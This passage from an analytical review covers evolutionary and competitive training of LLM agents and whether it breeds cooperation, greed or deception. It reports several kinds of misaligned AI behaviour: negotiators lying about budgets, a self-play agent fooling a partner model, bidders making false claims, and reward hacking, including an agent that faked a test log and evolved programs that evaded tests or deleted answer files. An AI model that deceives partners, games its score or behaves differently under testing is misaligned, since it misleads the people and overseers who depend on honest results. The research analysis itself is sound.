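The six agents with the most wealth at the end of each game survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' written strategies and wrote their own versions. The prompt told agents that the best-performing half would survive. There was no control in which the program chose survivors at random.

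Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations for ten generations with each of three models. Average wealth rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then collapsed. Two of the five Claude runs failed. Agents in those two gave away an average of 44% and 47% in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the three that succeeded. The researchers suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one.

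The covariance term in Price's equation measures how much selection contributed to the change in donations. If each survivor counts as leaving two copies, this term is half the difference between the average donation of the survivors and that of the agents that dropped out. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run, but in only two of the best GPT-4o run. This is consistent with Claude's populations punishing free-riders and GPT-4o's not doing so, though Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as quite weak.

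They also noticed that Claude's new agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies those agents had read, while GPT-4o's often gave less. This difference belongs to the transmission term, and it could have produced much of both trends even if the program had picked survivors at random. The decline in GPT-4o's giving is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured free-riding.

### Aggressive strategies in repeated games

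Agents that play the same partner many times can retaliate directly. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studied this with four recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using a test from Willis et al. (2025). Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a model from the same provider turned them into code. In *Not a Monolith* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar then tested models from four Chinese laboratories, using GPT-5.4 Mini to code all their strategies.

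Each population had 12 agents, initially four with each attitude, and matches lasted 1,000 rounds. An agent inherited only its attitude and drew a random strategy of that type for each match. The program kept replacing randomly chosen agents with copies of others, picked with probability proportional to their payoffs, until all 12 had the same attitude. There was no separate control, but in theory each attitude would take over in a third of the runs if payoffs made no difference.

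The table gives results for strategies that the models wrote in response to a direct prompt. Each player scores 3 a round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

| Model | Aggressive player's payoff against a cooperative one | Aggressive takeovers | Aggressive takeovers with 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89 | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24 | 2% | 20% |
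| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.40 | 14% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.08 | 2% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.10 | 9% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.00 | 1% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.88 | 2% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.84 | 8% | 35% |

Without random errors, selection worked strongly against aggression. A player that defects on a cooperator gets 5 for that round, but the cooperative strategies soon stopped cooperating with aggressive ones. With GPT-5.4 Mini, aggressive players averaged 1.08 a round against cooperative players, while cooperative players earned 3 a round with one another.

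Errors removed much of this protection. When the program flipped 10% of moves at random, takeovers by Qwen's aggressive strategies rose from 1% to 44%, well above the neutral baseline. Retaliation may explain this too, because an accidental defection can lead two cooperative players to retaliate against each other. In populations that began with eight aggressive agents out of 12, where the baseline was 67%, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 80% of runs with errors, depending on the model and prompt.

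An "aggressive" label does not always indicate exploitation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, aggressive takeovers in the absence of errors rose from 2% to 23%. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that such refinement may make aggression more viable. But the gap between the average cooperation rates of the aggressive and cooperative strategies also narrowed, from 56 percentage points to 16. Two of the refined aggressive players earned 2.43 a round against each other, which is possible only if they cooperated much of the time. Some of these takeovers were therefore by strategies that had become less exploitative.

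In the Chinese study, the choice of model to write the code had little effect on how often aggressive strategies took over. When a second model rewrote a tenth of the code, that rate changed by at most 4 percentage points for any laboratory's directly prompted strategies. It was less clear whether cooperative or neutral strategies won most often, but the two almost always cooperated with each other, so the difference matters little here.

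*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes an experiment that copied and altered the agents' prompts. Fifty GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on different networks for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every network, although GPT-4o populations had become less generous in the donor game. More cooperative agents had higher fitness on most networks, but not when every agent was linked to every other or only to a central agent. This resembles the evolutionary models, in which cooperators usually do worse in a well-mixed population. The language of the prompts also affected cooperation, and populations prompted in Hindi drifted towards defection.

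### Groups of four and groups of 64

Retaliation becomes harder in a large group because withholding cooperation from one free-rider also hurts everyone else. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three AI models and told it to be selfish or collective. The researchers had first asked each model to write 512 strategies for each attitude and game, so the simulation could run without calling the models again.

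In every generation, the program put users into random groups for at least four games of 20 rounds. Each user then looked at one random peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + exp(−d))

where d is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Equal payoffs gave a 50% chance of copying, and the largest possible gap raised it to 73%. Users who switched drew a new strategy of the matching type. Occasionally, a user's model or attitude also changed at random.

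The researchers ran 100 populations of each kind for 2,000 generations. They don't report a run without selection, but because random changes favoured neither attitude, about half the users would be collective on average if payoffs had no effect. Efficiency in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible group total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 |
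|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selection favoured the selfish instruction in all three games when groups had 64 members. When groups had four members, selection favoured the selfish instruction less strongly in the first two games and slightly favoured the collective instruction in the third.

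Part of the reason is that each player's contribution makes less difference in a larger group. In the public goods game, the program doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 from it in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. If each of the other players contributes with a probability of one half, a player's own contribution decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of four and about 10% of the time in a group of 64.

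Willis and colleagues think group selection also helped in small groups, since some small groups contain only collective users and do very well. But random grouping does not by itself make collective users more likely than selfish ones to have collective partners. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four, which averages out lucky groups, also made little difference. Reciprocity seems a likelier explanation, because most strategies responded to how many others had cooperated, and one player's behaviour is much easier to notice among four players than among 64.

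### Repetition, mediators and contracts

Changing the rules of a game can reverse the direction of selection. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas in every combination, each instructed to maximise its own points. They then started the models at equal shares and ran replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, which increased the shares of better-scoring models.

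Here, the population inherits only the choice of model. The models do not change and there are no mutations, so the transmission term is zero and any shift in the population's make-up comes from selection. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average payoff with equal shares | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
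| Repeated game | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In single games, most of the models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four dilemmas and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. Selection removed GPT-4o, which left the others with almost no models to exploit.

In the repeated version, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a match lasted five rounds on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each earn 2 per round, or 10 over five rounds. A player that always defects earns 3 in the first round, but if its partner then stops cooperating, it earns only 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 7. Retaliation therefore makes exploitation unprofitable, as it did in the longer matches.

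A mediator plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, and can be designed to cooperate only if every player delegates. A contract sets payments between players for particular moves. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous to GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which occasionally defected. Selection reduced those two models' shares of the population, and Claude's payoff improved.

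Tewolde and colleagues could not apply replicator dynamics to reputation, because partners changed every round and there was no fixed table of payoffs between models. Without selection, reputation raised average payoffs only to between 0.23 and 0.32. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

The researchers also prove that cooperation can be stable under these rules, but universal defection remains stable too. Selection could therefore produce a different outcome if the starting population were less cooperative. Selection also acted on only six general-purpose models, none of them trained to exploit the rules.

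### A market that selected for wrong answers

Selection can make agents less useful even if they never interact. In an experiment from October 2026, Pilgrim and colleagues gave all 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as subtracting one product of two five-digit numbers from another. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that each agent inherited.

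Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market deducted 500 for each wrong answer, and the other deducted 1 for each token (a short piece of text) the agent produced. Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt, and the program replaced each one with an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Fitness therefore depended first on staying solvent and then on profit per round.

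The agents had no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory. The model that rewrote their prompts had no information about which market the prompts were for, and was instructed only to vary the text. The neutral condition had no payments, and each round the program replaced two random agents with altered copies of others chosen at random. Each condition had ten runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
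|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The original agents would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either market. In the first, an agent with 37% accuracy lost an average of 215 units a round and needed at least 80% accuracy to break even. In the second, an agent that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and could use at most 100 tokens to break even.

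The apparent effect of selection depends on whether final accuracy is compared with its starting level or with the neutral condition. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points but ended 57 points below the neutral result. In the market with fines, it rose by 57 points but ended only 27 points above the neutral result. Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition. That rise was not statistically significant, though rewriting prompts may itself have tended to produce more careful agents. The comparison with the neutral condition is also imperfect because the market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so its prompts were rewritten fewer times.

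Nobody in the token market rewarded wrong answers. Accuracy fell because agents that wrote out more of their working were more often right, with a correlation of 0.82 between tokens and accuracy. If copying depends only on token use, its covariance with accuracy is roughly

slope of accuracy on tokens × covariance of copying with tokens

Because the slope is positive and selection made the other covariance negative, accuracy also declined. Prompts in this market came to include instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

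The low-accuracy agents collected money for poor work, which harmed whoever wanted correct answers. But they took nothing from other agents and did not need to deceive anyone, because the market paid them whether or not anyone believed their answers. The experiment shows that selection can spread a harmful trait without rewarding it directly, but it does not show that selection favours lying.

### Copying weights instead of prompts

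The experiments described above copied instructions or choices of model. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) applied population-based training to parts of a model's weights. Its agents were adapters, small sets of trainable weights attached to a shared model that stayed fixed. Four teacher adapters wrote programming problems, four student adapters tried to solve them, and a separate program checked the answers.

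The matchmaker favoured pairs of similar strength. Every ten training steps, the program replaced the lowest-rated quarter of the teachers and of the students with altered or combined copies of higher-rated ones. The copies inherited their parents' weights.

A teacher's reward was the share of its student's attempts that failed, or 0 if all of them failed. With eight attempts per problem, the reward was 0.875 for a problem the student solved once and 0 for an impossible one. Teachers therefore had an incentive to find their students' weaknesses, much like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, but not to set impossible problems.

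Creus Castanyer and colleagues report no deception or collusion between teachers and students in their main results. The students and teachers took turns in the lead, and the problems became more complex. The clearest shortcut appeared in the comparison system, in which a single agent both set and solved the problems. It drifted towards trivial programs, such as one that multiplied a number by three, and solved nearly all of them.

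Even one teacher and one student avoided that collapse, and the researchers conclude that separating the two roles caused most of the improvement. Their comparisons varied the number of adapters but did not isolate the effect of replacing weak ones, so the results are weak evidence about selection. They do show that PBT with opposed rewards need not produce obvious cheating.

### Why the base model matters so much

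Most of these experiments copy only a small part of what determines an agent's behaviour, such as a prompt or an attitude. The base model interprets what is inherited, and often writes the new variants too. It can therefore affect both terms in Price's equation: how much exploitation increases an agent's fitness, because it shapes how partners respond, and how copies differ from their parents.

The same instruction can produce very different behaviour in different models. In the public goods game, Willis and colleagues found that groups of only selfish Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite strategies still achieved good results, while groups of only selfish GPT-5.4 Mini strategies came close to the worst possible outcome. The effect of a rise in selfish users therefore depends on the model.

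A model's tendency to cooperate also varies by game. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies rarely took over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where partners could punish them. But in groups of 64, users who told the same model to be selfish made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. A game's familiarity may also matter. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or common in training text.

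Small differences at the start can also grow. This may have happened in the donor game, where the Claude populations whose first generation was less generous never established cooperation. Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. Zúñiga Bolívar found large differences between two Google models, and cautions that we can't tell which part of a model's training caused a result just from knowing which company provides it.

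The base model also determines which traits change together. In the arithmetic market, accuracy and token use were linked even without selection. Under the same token charge, a model that could solve the problems equally well without writing out its working might have come to use fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues tested only one model, so their result does not show how often selection for low token use would make other models less accurate.

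## Can competitive training produce exploitation without selection among agents?

A language model can learn from competition even when no program replaces one agent with a copy of another. The covariance in Price's equation is then zero, so any change in how much the model exploits others falls under the transmission term. Several recent experiments trained models this way, and many of the models became greedier or less honest.

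### Bargaining with a fixed partner

The simplest case has one learner and one partner that never changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over products from Amazon. The buyer had a private budget and the seller a private cost. For each deal, the buyer's reward was

(budget − price) / (budget − cost)

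and it got nothing if there was no deal. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the program blocked any sale below cost.

The buyer soon learned to open with very low offers, and sellers often walked away. It then raised its opening offers slightly, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of possible deals. On new products, it captured 84% of the gap between budget and cost in completed deals, compared with 24% before training and 44% for GPT-5.4. In one transcript, the buyer had a budget of $56 but told the seller it could go no higher than $30, and got the product for that price. The untrained model had offered its whole budget for the same product. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the buyer made false claims.

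*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) did measure honesty. In its game, a buyer and a seller exchange messages and make simultaneous offers, and they trade at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's price. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored each agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B in one role and kept its partner fixed.

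Training the buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the surplus, the gap between the buyer's and seller's price limits, and reduced the buyer's honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller raised prices by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the learning algorithm, and reduced the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72. With one algorithm, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money by trading.

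The agents' lower honesty may not explain their higher profits. The researchers also tested five untrained models in games where only one side was told the other's limit. The informed side scored only 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, yet it got just 28% to 42% of the surplus. Its misleading claims evidently helped it little, and the trained agents may have gained mainly by making tougher offers.

### Self-play in social dilemmas

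In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models through self-play in three ten-round games. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which raised each player's own reward and treated the other player as part of the environment, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families became greedy in all three games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated somewhat at first and then stopped. The researchers had labelled the moves A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

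In another of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then each claims some of the coins. If the claims total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both players see the hands and claims before the next round.

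The agents learned to claim all the coins, even though both would average more points if the coins always went to the player who values them more. Each player would then average 50 points a round, compared with 27.5 when both always claim everything and get five coins each. The player who values the coins less gains only 5 points by claiming them all, while its partner loses 50.

The agents reported their hands truthfully, perhaps because lying would not have helped against a partner that claims every coin regardless of what it hears.

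Lying did increase an agent's reward when its partner believed the lies. Piche and colleagues trained a new agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit it. In some games, the agent claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano showed the same pattern. The agent's reward was its own score in the game, with no bonus for deception.

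Piche and colleagues tested whether greed in self-play comes from a lack of older opponents by having Qwen play half its games against stored past versions of itself, as in a simple league. Qwen still became greedy in all three runs of each game. Variety may help more when it includes partners that behave quite differently, since Weis and colleagues got small networks to cooperate by mixing learners with random fixed strategies.

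Self-play also made bargaining less efficient. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model in both roles, prices usually moved in the seller's favour and the players closed fewer deals. In games where only one side knew the other's limit, the players lost up to 14% of the available surplus. The seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 or 0.43 when neither side knew the other's limit. In one transcript from the paper, the trained model's messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training, but its offers went past the other side's limit.

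Self-play can reward unhelpful answers even when the model has no partner to exploit. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model both set tasks and answered them. In some runs, it earned a high score by answering most requests in Python, whether or not that was useful.

Defection can also spread without learning. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes larger models that always cooperated with their own copies in the prisoner's dilemma. When these larger models played a small model that defected, both sides ended up defecting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that most of 16 models cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves. Adding one defector to a mixed league could therefore reduce cooperation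 before any agent learns or is copied.

### Training for an audience's approval

Competition for an audience can make a model mislead people who aren't competing. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different personalities, who compared two messages from the same model about the same product, candidate or news story. Training then made that model more likely to write messages like the one most of them preferred. This process selected among one model's messages, not among agents.

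The table gives results for a second version, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
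| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to be truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, where training reduced disinformation by more than a quarter.

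The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look more uniform than it is. El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Their election figures combine results from different models. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is the result for Qwen, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

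Misleading claims can't explain most of the models' success in sales. Llama's win rate was 5.9 points above an even split, but the share of its pitches that were misleading rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, these pitches would account for 0.3 of the 5.9 points. In Qwen's social media posts, they could account for at most 3.1 of 7.5 points. The audiences may have preferred a more confident or vivid style that also included more false details. If so, dishonesty spread as a side effect, much as wrong answers did in the market that charged agents for tokens.

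Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons. However, the rise in misleading content depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, average misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18%, but average disinformation in elections did not change. They also compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could have come from training a model on its own writing.

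### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also learn from competition by revising its own prompt. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models in 50 bidding scenarios. Two bidders compete for a job, and the client who chooses between them cannot check their claims. In one scenario, neither bidder can honestly promise what the client wants, which is a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs ten days but charges at least $6,500.

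GPT-4o played the client and also counted false claims by comparing each bidder's statements with that bidder's private profile. After a session, the first bidder learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its instructions once. The second bidder did not revise its instructions. The table shows the first bidder's results under neutral revision, in which the prompts did not mention deception. The deception rate is the share of sessions with at least one false claim.

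| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Deception rate before | Deception rate after | False claims per session before | False claims per session after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
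| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Every model won more often and deceived slightly more after revising its instructions. When the prompts explicitly allowed deception, win rates rose from 0–12% to 24–56%, while deception rates stayed between 90% and 98%.

The models were already lying in most sessions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how deception first appears. The extra lies were also too few to explain the much larger rise in wins. Ying and colleagues think the agents learned to lie more convincingly, but the agents may also have become better at presenting their offers.

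The starting win rates are also puzzling. The client is prompted to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, but in the baseline that doesn't mention deception, they add up to between 4% and 12%. The client seems to have rejected both bidders most of the time, and the paper does not explain why. After revision, the first bidder still won less than half of its contests in this setting.

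### Guiding the revision

Ying and colleagues also gave agents instructions on how to revise. One set encouraged them to deceive, and another told them not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. These tests used only ten scenarios and three models (Qwen, Kimi and Gemini), and all three models had permission to deceive.

Under neutral revision, 82% of Gemini's turns contained a false claim, compared with about 40% with guidance towards honesty. Gemini won every contest with the honesty guidance. With guidance towards deception, Kimi won 90% of its contests, and 70% of its turns contained a false claim.

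The agents told to be honest still lied, so their results don't show that honesty worked at least as well as deception. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session under the honesty guidance, compared with about 3.7 under neutral revision, and they made them in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign of greater rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

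The researchers then tested instructions revised in one scenario on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every contest with instructions guided towards deception, while Qwen won 67% with those guided towards honesty. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers to new tasks better than honesty does. But both sets of agents may have been deceptive, and a difference of three scenarios in nine is small.

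### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is stable in this sense if a few individuals using any other strategy would do worse in a population where almost everyone uses it. (If a newcomer does equally well against the common strategy, the common strategy must do better against the newcomer than newcomers do against one another.)

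The bidding experiment had no population, no copying and only one round of revision. Only the first bidder revised, so the experiment did not show how honest bidders would do once all their rivals had become better at deception. To test that, one would fill a population with deceptive bidders, add a few honest ones and see which won more contracts.

A strategy can succeed while few agents use it and still be unstable, as bluffing is in the game of threats. Distrust usually limits deception, but the client in the bidding experiment never learned to distrust bidders.

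The experiment shows that an agent can become slightly more deceptive after feedback on a contest, without any selection among agents. A further experiment would have to test whether copying the winners strengthens this tendency.

### Learning to reciprocate

Learning from one's own results does not have to end in greed. For social dilemmas, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which takes account of the partner's rewards. Reinforcement learning makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage, A₁, with

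A₁ + βγA₂S

Here A₂ is the partner's advantage, S is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, weighted toward recent ones, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is a discount factor.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. Ordinary learning would make cooperation less likely. Now suppose there has been one earlier round, and use the researchers' settings for the prisoner's dilemma (β = 0.5, γ = 0.9). If the agent's advantage in that round was 2, then S is 1.8 and the total is −1 + 2.43 = 1.43, so cooperation becomes more likely. If it was −2, the total is −3.43, and cooperation becomes even less likely than under ordinary learning. The agent therefore learns to help partners when the game has gone well for it and to withhold help when it has gone badly.

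In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and stopped cooperating with defectors after the first round. The next table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators learned from the pair's total reward, and the defectors learned from their own.

| Payoff to | Against a reciprocator (Advantage Alignment) | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
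|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |
| Cooperator | 37.1 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Defector | 30.0 | 50.6 | 27.5 |

Cooperators did very well together but lost heavily to defectors. Reciprocators lost only slightly to defectors, though they took some advantage of cooperators. When the researchers froze a reciprocator and trained a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new agent learned to cooperate instead of exploiting it.

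Training against past versions of the agents helped more with this method. In a game where players divided hats, books and balls without talking, agents averaged 111 points when they trained partly against their past versions. Without those opponents, they averaged 83, about the same as greedy players.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. In all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, the model's output became malformed. Training also needs access to the partner's rewards, which competing companies might not share.

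Piche and colleagues did not copy successful agents, but their agents' payoffs give a rough test of evolutionary stability. A rare defector among reciprocators would earn 30.0 while the others earned 41.6, so defection could not spread if copying depended on average payoff. A rare reciprocator among defectors would earn 26.2 while the others earned 27.5, so defection looks stable too, although this gap is about the size of the variation between runs. In a large, randomly matched population of only these two types, reciprocators would earn more than defectors once they made up more than about 10% of the population. A program that copied the winner of each match would instead favour defectors, which beat reciprocators 30.0 to 26.2.

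## Do populations learn to exploit the game's rules or the score?

An agent that reciprocates can stop cooperating with a partner that exploits it, but a scoring program has no such defence, so an agent that exploits a bug in the program keeps gaining points until the designer notices the bug.

### How copying spreads a flaw

A program that copies the highest scorers also copies whatever inflated their scores. Suppose half the agents in a population solve 60% of their tasks, and the other half solve 50% but use a bug that adds 20 points. Their scores are 60 and 70, so copies of the agents that use the bug replace the others. The average score rises from 65 to 70, while the share of tasks solved falls from 55% to 50%.

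If one of 30 agents finds a bug that always puts it at the top, PBT's truncation selection would typically spread the bug to all 30 in seven rounds, with the number of agents that have it rising from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 14, 20, 26 and then 30.

A larger population also makes more attempts. If each altered copy has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the bug, a run that makes 100 copies finds it about 10% of the time, and a run that makes 3,000 finds it about 95% of the time. A single agent also makes many attempts if it trains long enough, but in a population only one agent has to succeed.

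*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same danger in populations of programs that language models write and revise. Its system has a separate agent read every program that passes the evaluation, and programs suspected of cheating can't be used as parents for new ones. A trick that this agent misses could still spread.

### Hide-and-seek

Learning agents can find such flaws without any copying. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of one to three agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders got 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers got the opposite score. They couldn't move for the first 40% of each game.

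After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfing" the box to the shelter. The simulation let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent could stand on a box, grip it and move along with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

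An early version of the game had no outer boundary. According to *AI Finds A Way*, hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, so the researchers had to enclose the space and penalise agents for leaving it. Hiders also found an angle at which they could push a ramp through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach.

All the agents shared one neural network, and Baker and colleagues note that they didn't need PBT. Learning and competition therefore produced these tricks without selection among agents. Competition also limited surfing, because it gave the hiders a reason to learn a defence. Opponents have no reason to learn a defence against a bug that harms only the designer.

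### Playing dead

Selection alone can produce similar tricks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and that could run and replicate faster if they performed certain tasks. He wanted to know how they withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to block mutations that sped up replication. Whenever an organism mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

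Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They looked inactive in the test but replicated quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

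Playing dead fits the functional definition of deception, since it made the test give a false result and spread for that reason. The organisms could not learn, so the behaviour came from mutation and selection. Screening a training population for bad behaviour carries the same risk, because removing the agents that fail a test favours those that behave differently while being tested.

Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software and gives more offspring to programs that pass more tests. When the tests checked only whether a sorting program's output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, one program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all the others received perfect scores. Deleting the files gave that program no advantage over the others, so the behavior could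 have spread only by chance while they all shared the benefit.

Players can sometimes beat opponents by exploiting a flaw in the rules. In a student competition at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player learned to make a move extremely far away. The other programs tried to expand their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited.

The organisers chose these accounts from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often evolution finds such flaws. Still, Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended.

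### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In newer systems, a language model writes the mutations. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built a growing archive of coding agents that shared a fixed language model but differed in the code around it, such as their file-editing tools. In each round, the program picks a parent, which analyzes its own test results and rewrites its code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to become parents.

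Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. That agent also solved 28.9% of the tasks in a different benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, so the gain did not come only from tricks specific to SWE-bench.

But the agents sometimes faked their work. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account of the project, describes an agent that wrote a false log of running and passing software tests, then later read the log and took its code to be correct. Sakana AI calls this reward hacking, but it is poor evidence that selection favoured faking. The underlying model tended to report tool use that never happened whenever its input grew very long, and an agent that relies on its own false log may well submit broken code and score lower.

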